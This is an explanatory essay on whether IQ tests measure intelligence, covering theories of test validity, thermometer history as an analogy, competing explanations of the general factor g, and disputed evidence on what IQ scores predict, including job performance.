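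This is a big improvement on defining intelligence as whatever the test measures, because the tester can be wrong. An IQ tester can claim that the scores behave as a theory of intelligence predicts. The strength of that evidence depends on how demanding the theory is, and theories of intelligence have not been very demanding. For example, a theory might predict that intelligence rises through childhood and goes with general knowledge and success at school, but the same is true of the number of books a child has read. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that when a network has many gaps, the definition it gives is "disturbingly loose". Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. If two tests should agree and don't, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the attribute.

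### What people conclude from a score

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and to what they do because of it. He therefore thought it was a mistake to call a test itself valid. With the bathroom scale, for example, "I've lost two kilos" is a valid interpretation of the reading, but "I weigh 73 kilos" is not.

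Messick described two main ways an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the attribute, as an intelligence test would if it contained only vocabulary. The scores can also depend on something irrelevant. A history test written in difficult prose will underestimate how much history poor readers know, and a reading test will overestimate the ability of anyone who already knows the passage. Similarly, AI systems can do well on benchmark questions that were in their training data. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. If a girl who has just moved to the United States gets a low score on an English vocabulary test, her teacher can reasonably conclude that she needs English lessons, but not that she is unintelligent.

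An IQ tester can make particular claims about particular people, each supported by its own evidence. Messick's approach became dominant and shaped the *Standards* that three American professional bodies publish jointly. *Validity* (Bandalos, 2018) describes the *Standards* as one of the most authoritative sources on measurement in the social sciences.

Messick controversially included the social consequences of testing in validity. If a test keeps capable children out of a good school because they read slowly, the harm is a sign that the scores reflect the wrong thing. But a school could also do harm with accurate scores. Messick recognised this difference and called the second case a problem of social policy. Even so, it seems clearer to ask separately whether a test is accurate and whether it should be used, so that people can call a test accurate and still object to its use.

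### Does intelligence cause the scores?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this definition, a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still measures weight, because heavier people make it give higher readings.

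This account demands the most of an IQ tester, who has to show that people really do differ in something called intelligence and that these differences cause their scores to differ. Correlations with grades or other tests can't establish that. Borsboom and colleagues want psychologists to study how the attribute produces the score instead. For digit span, the process is fairly easy to imagine, since people who can hold more items in mind can repeat longer strings of digits. Nobody has an equally clear explanation of how general intelligence makes someone better at all three of vocabulary, matrix puzzles and copying symbols.

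Even if the causal claim is true, it may be narrower than it seems. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues point out that when researchers model differences between people, the claim applies only to those differences, not to what goes on inside any one person. Intelligence could explain why Anna scores higher than Ben without being a quantity inside Anna that produces her answers.

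The two conditions also count too many tests as valid. Tiredness exists, and differences in tiredness cause differences in IQ scores, so under these conditions an IQ test is a valid measure of tiredness. You could call it a valid but terrible measure, but a clinician choosing a test needs "valid" to mean more than that. Still, Borsboom and colleagues seem right that a test can't measure something that doesn't exist.

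### Thermometers and price indexes

Some useful numbers don't measure a separate thing. To calculate a price index, statisticians choose a basket of goods such as bread, rent and fuel, give each a weight and add up the weighted prices. More expensive bread raises the index, not the other way around. Psychologists call this kind of measure formative. A thermometer is a reflective measure, because the temperature causes the reading.

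This affects whether you can change the parts of a measure and still measure the same thing. A thermometer still measures temperature if you replace its mercury with alcohol, but replacing the bread in a price index with cinema tickets gives you a different index. If intelligence causes test scores, any task that depends on it can help measure it, and adding more good tasks improves the measurement. If IQ is an index, choosing the tasks partly means deciding what to count.

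In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom say that IQ may well be an index, and that Boring would then have been right. There would be no hidden quantity for a better test to measure more accurately. The best test would be the one that predicted best, and it could even include the number of books a person owns. Whether *g* is a cause or an index depends on why scores on different tests correlate.

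The fact that IQ scores rank people doesn't show that the tests measure an attribute because, as Borsboom notes, total scores always produce a ranking. You could rank the whole population by adding each person's height to their number of cousins, but the ranking wouldn't measure any attribute.

### The circularity charge

Any account of validity requires evidence, and critics say that the evidence for IQ tests is circular. Binet chose his tasks by age and wanted the results to agree with teachers' judgments. Later testers cited agreement with school success as evidence that the tests worked. Akbay traces this circularity through the next few decades. Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's scale into English, distrusted it until he saw that it agreed with his assistants' opinions of the children at his institution. Terman checked his 1937 revision against his own earlier scale.

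Wechsler criticized the use of older tests and teachers' opinions to validate intelligence tests, but later used both as evidence for his own test. He objected that agreement with an older test is worth something only if that test is valid, and that teachers' opinions are a strange standard for Binet's test, which was designed to improve on them.

Test makers also built some of their results into the tests. In 1937 Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill dropped tasks that were "less 'fair' to one sex", so boys and girls had similar averages on their scale partly by design. They also picked tasks that would produce a bell curve. They acknowledged that they had to assume this curve to get equal units, and compared doing so to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

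So the bell curve, the equal averages and the agreement with teachers are not discoveries about intelligence. But other findings about IQ need not be circular. A correlation with something that test makers didn't use to choose the tasks is better evidence, provided that thing is independent of what they did use. Akbay doubts that some of the usual examples are independent, because getting a prestigious job depends on education, which depends on doing well at school.

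### How thermometers got better

Cronbach and Meehl thought a test's circular start was not a problem, because thermometers had started the same way. People first judged heat by touch, and accepted mercury as a measure of it because mercury expanded when things felt hotter. Eventually they trusted the thermometer more than their hands. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's scale because its results agreed with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a boy had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgment.

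The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature*, and the real story is less smooth. In 1693, according to a set of lecture slides on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own private standard. Using fixed points helped. A maker could mark the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between them equally. Unfortunately, thermometers with different liquids still disagreed everywhere in between, as these figures from NYU show:

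| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you need a thermometer you can already trust. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and test scores.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid measures temperature most accurately by mixing ice-cold and boiling water and calculating how hot the mixture should be. When the mixture should have been at 40 on his 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which the chemist John Dalton and others rejected.

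In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed hardly any theory. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with different glass, read 354. Air thermometers agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. This was a good reason to prefer air to mercury at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. Physicists later developed kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. Chang calls this sort of progress epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

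### Where the comparison fails

IQ tests do well on something like Regnault's test, since people who take the same test twice get similar scores, but this only shows that the tests are reliable. Different IQ tests also rank people similarly, though this is less impressive when their makers have borrowed tasks from one another and checked new tests against old ones. Physicists could check whether two thermometers gave the same number at every point on the scale, but two IQ tests would have the same average and spread even if they measured completely different things, because publishers set those figures in advance.

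*Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) distinguishes thermometers from thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another but not by how much. IQ tests seem closer to thermoscopes. Psychologists have no fixed point like the melting point of ice, because the performance that earns an IQ of 100 changes with the population. They also can't copy De Luc's experiment, which checked thermometers by mixing hot and cold water to get a known temperature in between, because two people's intelligence can't be combined that way.

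Akbay thinks the most important difference between thermometers and IQ tests is that physicists developed a theory of heat along with their thermometers, and used each to improve the other. How mercury behaves in boiling water doesn't define temperature, but the tasks in an IQ test come close to defining what the test measures. Researchers have looked in the brain for evidence about intelligence that doesn't depend on the tests, but they usually decide whether a brain feature matters for intelligence by checking whether it correlates with IQ.

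Akbay calls the process "degenerate bootstrapping" and points out that the content of the main intelligence tests has hardly changed. The label may be too harsh for a field only about 120 years old, since Regnault was working a century and a half after Halley's complaint, though thermometers had changed a great deal by then. Regnault gave up mercury at high temperatures because he had learned something about mercury and glass. The closest recent parallel in intelligence testing is probably Pearson's use of the CHC model to revise the WAIS, but that model came from correlations between tests.

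## Why scores on different mental tests rise and fall together

The correlations behind the CHC model are among the most reliable findings in psychology. People who are good at defining words tend to be good at mentally rotating shapes, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. Hundreds of studies have confirmed this pattern, called the positive manifold, in people, and researchers have since looked for it in AI models and in birds, as in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). Hardly anyone doubts the pattern, but psychologists disagree about its cause.

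### Spearman's common cause

In 1904 Charles Spearman looked at how well schoolchildren did in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling pitches apart. Children who did well in one tended to do well in the others. He inferred that all six depended on a single thing, *g*, and that each also depended on something specific to it, such as an ear for pitch. He later suggested that *g* might be a kind of mental energy.

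To see how the inference works, take four tests and express every score in standard deviations from the average. Spearman's model of each test is:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with *g*, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, matrix puzzles 0.7, arithmetic 0.6 and coding 0.5. If all you know about Anna is that she scored one standard deviation above average in vocabulary, your best guess is that she is 0.8 standard deviations above average in *g* and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 above average in matrix puzzles. That 0.56 is also the correlation between the two tests. The correlation between any two tests is likewise the product of their loadings, so vocabulary correlates 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.40 with coding, matrix puzzles correlate 0.42 with arithmetic and 0.35 with coding, and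 arithmetic correlates 0.30 with coding.

Nobody can observe *g*, so Spearman needed a way to check the model using only the correlations. Split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. There are three ways to do this, and they all give 0.168:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42

The three products must be equal, because each is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 in a different order. Other patterns of correlation give unequal products. For example, if two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, two spatial tests correlate at 0.7, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3, the products are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09.

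When psychologists tried larger sets of tests, they found that similar tests correlate more strongly than *g* alone can explain. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed several separate abilities and no *g*, but those abilities turned out to correlate with one another too. Most psychologists settled on a hierarchy like the CHC model, with *g* at the top. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in scores on a varied set of tests.

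Kovacs and Conway point out that factor analysis can extract a general factor from any table of correlations that are all positive. This is a mathematical theorem, so *g* in the statistical sense is just another description of the positive manifold. Finding *g* again and again is therefore no further evidence of a common cause.

### The same correlations without *g*

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small, independent processes, so that a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on a random selection of these processes, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in them.

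Suppose vocabulary draws at random on 64 percent of 10,000 processes, matrix puzzles on 49 percent, arithmetic on 36 percent and coding on 25 percent. Vocabulary then uses 6,400 processes and matrix puzzles use 4,900. Because the draws are random, matrix puzzles will also use about 49 percent of the vocabulary processes, or 3,136. The correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900. This gives 3,136 / 5,600, or 0.56, the same as in Spearman's model. In general, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares.

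| Pair of tests | Spearman: loadings multiplied | Thomson: expected shared processes | Correlation in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and matrices | 0.8 × 0.7 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.6 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and coding | 0.8 × 0.5 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Matrices and arithmetic | 0.7 × 0.6 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Matrices and coding | 0.7 × 0.5 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
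| Arithmetic and coding | 0.6 × 0.5 | 900 | 0.30 |

A psychologist who saw only the last column would extract the same *g*, with the same loadings, whichever model was true. So you can't tell from the correlations alone whether a common cause exists. In 2009, David Bartholomew, Ian Deary and Martin Lawn showed mathematically that no statistical method can distinguish the two kinds of model.

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because each draws on many mental processes and shares some of them with other tests. If testers could build tests that each measured a single, different process, those tests wouldn't correlate. Some findings roughly fit this prediction. Kovacs and Conway describe work by Douglas Detterman, who concluded that very simple mental tasks don't correlate with one another, although each correlates modestly with *g*. The lack of correlation between the tasks is hard to explain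 if a single source affects performance on all of them.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) summarises three objections to sampling from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both believed in a real *g*. First, some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although they should draw on few processes. Second, repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks must share many processes, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, whereas under sampling it should cause a general one. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust. The objections also seem to depend on the assumption that tests sample processes at random, which a defender of sampling could give up.

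### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam proposed a different explanation, mutualism. Children start with separate abilities, and each ability helps others to develop. A child with a large vocabulary can put a problem into words and reason about it more easily, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Van der Maas borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another. The growth of ability *i* is:

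d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*) + *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*

- *x<sub>i</sub>* is the child's current level of the ability, and the left side is how fast that level is rising.
- *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*) is the growth the ability would manage by itself. *a<sub>i</sub>* sets the speed, and *K<sub>i</sub>* is the limit. Growth is slow at first, then speeds up, then falls to zero as the ability reaches its limit.
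- *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>* is the help from all the other abilities. *M<sub>ij</sub>* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

Each limit *K* is a weighted average of a genetic and an environmental part. In the basic model the limits are uncorrelated, so a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no more likely than other children to have a high limit for reasoning.

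Growth stops when the right side is zero. Dividing through by *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* and rearranging gives a much simpler equation for the final level:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. A child whose limits are both 100 ends up at 125 in both. A child with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 140 reaches 133 in reasoning and 167 in vocabulary, so the higher vocabulary limit raises both abilities. If the two limits vary equally across a population and are uncorrelated, the final abilities still correlate at about 0.38.

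Abilities can help each other only weakly, and van der Maas and colleagues note that a few may even hinder each other, without destroying the positive manifold. The theory is therefore consistent with the fact that practice at one skill often does little for very different skills.

A mutualism model can also predict exactly the same correlations as Spearman's model, as Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) showed in *Extending psychometric network analysis* by fitting both to Spearman's own school data. In Spearman's model, the loadings on *g* range from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music. The mutualism model has no *g*, and the subjects influence one another directly, with the strongest link between classics and French (0.28) and the weakest between pitch and music (0.07).

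### A bottleneck in attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but it gives the most important role to executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating what you remember and ignoring distractions. You need these for verbal puzzles, spatial puzzles and almost any other difficult task, while the ability to rotate shapes is useful for far fewer. No single executive process has to be involved in every test.

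Thomson simply added processes together, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as spatial processing, but not between domains. The chance of solving a puzzle is the product of the chances of meeting its demands in each domain:

*P*(correct) = *P*<sub>executive</sub> × *P*<sub>spatial</sub> × …

Each of these chances is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*S*</sup>). To get *S*, you take the person's level on each relevant process, subtract the puzzle's difficulty in that domain, multiply the difference by how sharply the puzzle separates people, and add up the results.

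Suppose someone has a 90 percent chance of meeting the executive demands of a spatial puzzle. Raising their chance on the spatial part from 50 to 90 percent raises their chance of solving the puzzle from 45 to 81 percent. For someone with a 30 percent chance on the executive part, the same improvement raises the chance of solving it only from 15 to 27 percent. Executive processes act as a bottleneck, so people with weak ones fail many kinds of tests for the same reason. The theory therefore predicts stronger correlations between tests among people with low scores, and many researchers have found this pattern.

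The psychologist John Duncan's experiments illustrate the bottleneck. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud only the letters on one side. Towards the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. Nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 neglected this cue, and hardly anyone above 100 did. Those who neglected it had understood the instruction but lost track of it, since they could repeat it correctly afterwards and performed normally once the experimenters pointed out their errors trial by trial.

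A more direct test counted against the theory. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, reanalysed data on 228 adults who had taken an intelligence test, a sustained-attention task, a task that required ignoring distracting arrows, and a test of how quickly they made simple choices. If *g* comes from several overlapping processes, the two kinds of attention should account for different parts of the positive manifold. Instead, both kinds of attention and decision speed accounted for the same part, which looks more like a single cause. But the study covered only two kinds of attention, and other executive processes might behave differently. Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, experimentally varied a task's demands and found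 that the two processes were crucial together but not alone. This fits the idea of joint demands somewhat better.

### The case for a real *g*

People who believe *g* is real don't all mean the same thing by it. Linda Gottfredson describes it as a highly general capability for processing complex information of any type. Jensen thought it reflected differences in something like the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability. He denied that *g* was itself a mental process like learning or memory, writing that a process can be discovered by watching one person but a factor only by comparing several.

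This difference affects how to interpret the evidence from brain damage. An injury can ruin someone's spatial ability and leave their verbal ability intact, or do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used one general ability for both. That seems a good objection to Gottfredson's version but a weaker one to Jensen's, because something shared could affect every ability even if each also depends on its own parts of the brain, which can be damaged separately.

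The best argument for a real *g* is that different sets of tests produce the same one. If *g* depended on the tasks a test maker happened to choose, different sets of tasks should produce different general factors. In 2004, Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues compared the *g* factors from several large and varied sets of tests and found them practically identical. People who rank high on one *g* rank high on the others, as you would expect if all the sets measured the same thing.

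This result shows that *g* isn't an accident of one test, but Thomson's sampling theory also predicts it. If each of two batteries contains dozens of tests, and each test draws on thousands of his 10,000 processes, both total scores will reflect nearly the whole pool and will agree almost perfectly. Similarly, two statisticians who track large baskets of different goods will get similar figures for inflation, even though the overall price level doesn't set the price of any one good.

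Realists' other main argument is biological. *g* correlates with brain volume and cortical thickness, and it is substantially heritable. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* (2022) notes that family studies have long suggested a genetic basis for the positive manifold, and that more recent work has found specific genetic variants associated with the overlap between different abilities. A realist can argue that this genetic basis would be odd if *g* were only a statistical summary.

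However, a single genetic factor describes the overlap poorly. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) fitted a single factor to 12 cognitive tests from the UK Biobank, a very large health study. That model scored 0.71 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A model with three correlated genetic factors scored 0.96. Spearman's single factor had much the same problem when psychologists tried larger sets of tests. Realists can make the same reply here, because a *g* above the three factors can nearly always account for the positive correlations among them. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) did extract a single genetic *g* from 12 tests, but only to remove as much of the overlap as possible, and it acknowledges that a hierarchy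 would fit best.

Mutualism can also explain why some genes correlate with *g*. If a gene raises a child's limit for vocabulary, and vocabulary helps reasoning to grow, the gene will correlate with both, and so with *g*, without acting on anything general. To rule this out, realists would need to show what *g* is and how it affects performance. They have proposed mental energy, working memory, the brain's plasticity and the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, but none of these has won general acceptance. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, is one of the more promising candidates, but Kovacs and Conway say it explains only about 10 percent of the differences in *g*.

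### Evidence that could separate the theories

The psychologist Gilles Gignac made two objections to mutualism. If abilities become correlated because growth in one promotes growth in others, the positive manifold should be weak in young children and strengthen as they grow, but he found that *g* was stable from about age 3. He also thought mutual influences were very unlikely to produce correlations that a single factor could account for. They should leave some correlation between broad abilities after *g* is removed, but in several data sets he found none.

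Van der Maas and Kan (2016), in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"*, answered the argument about tidiness with simulations, which they say show that its main premise is false. The fit to Spearman's school data also shows that mutual influences *can* produce a perfectly tidy pattern, though the researchers chose the influences to match. The objection about small children seems harder to answer. Some studies have found that correlations between abilities increase during childhood, and others have not. Supporters of mutualism could say that abilities mostly strengthen one another before the age of 3, or that some common cause also contributes, but both replies make the theory less distinctive.

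Some researchers have compared how well *g* models and network models fit adults' test scores. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) explains that in a *g* model, tests have no direct connection once the factors are accounted for. A network model has no hidden factors and connects the tests directly. Kan and colleagues used scores from 1,800 people on the fourth edition of the WAIS and from two other data sets, and the network fitted better each time. Their simulations suggested that this wasn't just because networks are more flexible. Still, a connection between arithmetic and digit span could mean that one helps the other to develop or that both use the same process, and testing adults once can't show which.

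It is more informative to follow people over time. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave a vocabulary test and a matrix test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They compared three explanations of how the scores changed:

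- a growing *g* raises both abilities;
- people invest fluid ability in acquiring knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse (this was Cattell's theory);
- each helps the other, as in mutualism.

The mutualism model fitted the data best by a wide margin. Among people who started with the same matrix reasoning score, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised effect of 0.20). People who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary (0.14). Both effects are fairly small. Kievit and colleagues thought it most likely that *g* and mutualism operate together.

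Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, repeated the study with 227 children, tested at about ages 6, 7 and 8. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning was larger, at 0.33 and 0.45 in successive years, as the earlier paper had predicted for younger children. To check that their method wasn't biased towards mutualism, they also simulated 1,000 sets of data in which a growing *g* was the true cause. The method correctly chose the *g* model for 999 of them.

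But both studies may have mistaken chance variation in scores for real growth. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a game of darts. A professional who averages 26 points and a beginner who averages 16 both happen to score 15. The professional will probably improve far more in the next round, although neither has become better at darts. Similarly, if two teenagers with very different vocabularies get the same matrix score, the one with the larger vocabulary is probably better at reasoning and scored below their usual level. Their score will tend to rise next time even if vocabulary does not improve reasoning.

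When Sorjonen and colleagues simulated people whose abilities never changed, this kind of analysis still often showed an effect on growth. They then reanalysed Kievit's data backwards, predicting the earlier scores from the later ones. A real effect on growth should turn negative when the analysis is reversed, but the estimates stayed positive, although they were too small to be statistically significant. Without adjustment for people's starting scores, the estimated effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains fell from 0.20 to −0.02.

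This seriously weakens the evidence for mutualism but doesn't refute the theory. In the growth equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its limit. People with large vocabularies also tend to start with better reasoning, so they may have less room to improve, and an analysis that ignores starting scores could hide a real benefit of vocabulary. Kievit's simulations don't settle the matter either, because they tested the case of a growing *g*, not that of two stable abilities measured with noisy tests.

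The same argument recurred in 2026. In April, *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) reported on a study of Chinese schoolchildren in which Ren and colleagues concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. In August, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) replied in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* that the study hadn't established this. They didn't have the original data on the 160 children, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the type of model that Ren and colleagues had used showed a benefit, and even there the effect of reasoning on later learning wasn't significant. A model in which neither ability affected the other fitted very well.

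An experiment would avoid this problem, since children assigned to a programme at random should be no luckier on the first test than the others. *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analysed a large randomised trial of a reading programme for children in the first three grades of American schools. The programme raised their scores in mathematics as well as reading. Mutualism predicts this, but children have to read mathematics questions, so better readers might do better on the test without being any better at mathematics.

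If a growing *g* drove development, a child's abilities should tend to speed up and slow down together. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that followed children over time, and the results fit this prediction poorly. In one study, researchers tested children three times, a year apart. The correlations between abilities hardly changed, but the children who improved across abilities in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, researchers trained children aged 5 to 7 in attention over 30 sessions, and the trained skills were much less closely linked within each child than across children. Overall, *g* described differences between children well but was only weakly related to how any one child changed. These results also seem hard to reconcile with a simple form of mutualism, in which the strength with which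 abilities help each other grow never changes.

### If *g* is only an index

None of this evidence establishes a single cause or rules one out. A mixture of causes seems more plausible than any of the pure theories. Some influences may affect the whole brain, many tests may share some of the same processes, and some abilities may help others to grow. If so, *g* would be at least partly a summary of different things, as a price index is a summary of different prices.

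In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue that if *g* were only an index, looking for it in the genome or the brain would be hopeless. They compare *g* to health. There are no genes for health in general, and surgeons will never find health in a particular part of the body. It would still make sense to look for working memory, which may well be a real capacity with its own processes.

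Testers could also change the tasks to suit what a society values, for instance by adding computational thinking if it became more important. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom doubt that such a test should be said to "measure" anything. Anyone who insisted on the word would have to accept Boring's definition, because an intelligence test would then measure only its own total score.

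## What IQ scores predict and what changes them

Even if IQ is only an index, it can be useful, as a price index is. Children with higher IQs tend to do better at school and later at work, and to live longer.

### School, old age and survival

Of the things intelligence scores predict, school results are the least surprising, since early testers chose tasks partly because children's results on them agreed with teachers' judgments. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with about 105,000 pupils and estimated that intelligence scores correlate with school grades at 0.54, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of scores. Ian Deary and colleagues had found a stronger relationship in 2007, when they followed more than 70,000 English children from a test at 11 to their national exams at 16. The general factor in the test correlated at 0.81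 with the general factor in the exam results. Correlations with individual subjects varied, and were about 0.77 for mathematics but 0.43 for art.

The best evidence on stability comes from Scotland. On 1 June 1932, schools gave the same test to 87,498 children, nearly everyone in the country born in 1921. Decades later, Deary and Lawrence Whalley found the records and traced some of the people. Their scores at age 11 and at nearly 80 correlated at about 0.7. When 106 of the survivors took the test again at age 90, their scores correlated at 0.54 with those from 1932, or 0.67 after correcting for the survivors' scores varying less than those of the original children.

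Many of the others had died, and those with low scores had tended to die earlier. In Aberdeen, a child who scored 15 points below another at age 11 was only 79 percent as likely to be alive at 76. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and colleagues combined 16 studies of about 1.1 million people in several countries, and found that people who scored 15 points higher in youth had a 24 percent lower risk of dying during the study period. Adjusting for the parents' social class hardly changed the difference, but adjusting for the person's own class as an adult reduced it by about a third, and adjusting for education reduced it by about half.

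Those adjustments are hard to interpret. If intelligence helps people get an education and a safe job, and these help them live longer, adjusting for education and jobs removes part of the real effect. But education and safe jobs might protect people whatever their intelligence, or a healthy body from birth might improve both test scores and survival.

An IQ test at 11 predicts death at 70, but that doesn't mean it measures health. Gottfredson, who defends the tests, says that people can use a test for selection without knowing how it works, as she does with her car, as long as it does what they need. A psychologist who wants to explain why a particular child is struggling has to know what the test measures, and Gottfredson thinks prediction is necessary but not enough for this.

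### The argument over job performance

For two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It was based on studies in which the US Employment Service gave workers a set of ability tests and asked supervisors to rate the workers' performance. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between scores and ratings was 0.28, which Hunter raised to 0.51 by making two corrections.

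The first correction is for unreliable ratings, because random disagreement between supervisors lowers the observed correlation. Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, so he divided 0.28 by √0.60 and got 0.36.

The second correction is for restriction of range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts performance much less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. If employers hire mostly high scorers, the test will seem to predict performance less well among their employees than among applicants. Hunter found that scores within a job varied only about two thirds as much as scores in the whole workforce, so he raised his estimate from 0.36 to 0.51.

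Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reject this second correction because the employers in these studies had hired people in some other way, such as by interview, and not by their test scores. Hiring by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test reduces the spread of test scores by less than 10 percent, unless the employer rejects at least nine in ten applicants. A hiring method would have to correlate with the test at 0.8 or more to reduce the spread by a third, and Sackett and colleagues found no common method that did. They write that they had used and taught the old corrections themselves.

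They kept the correction for unreliable ratings and combined four sets of studies:

| Studies | Observed correlation | After correcting for unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 515 older US Employment Service studies | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 264 newer US Employment Service studies | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 93 European studies | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 12 British studies | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The average, weighted by the number of people, is 0.31. The figures for most other hiring methods also fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, now rank first.

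Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues argued about how much range restriction was possible without looking at the actual amount. The Employment Service's manual lists the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had used those figures. Employees can become more alike for many reasons besides hiring. Weak workers get fired, strong ones get promoted, and people move towards jobs that suit them.

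This seems a good reply to the claim that the restriction is negligible, but Hunter's correction may still be too large. He compared each job with the whole workforce, but the people who apply for a particular job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that the spread among applicants is about 10 percent smaller. With that adjustment, the usual formula gives about 0.46 for the medium-complexity jobs. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to a different group of critics, Sackett's team says it favours corrections when the necessary information exists, but many studies don't report how employers chose the workers.

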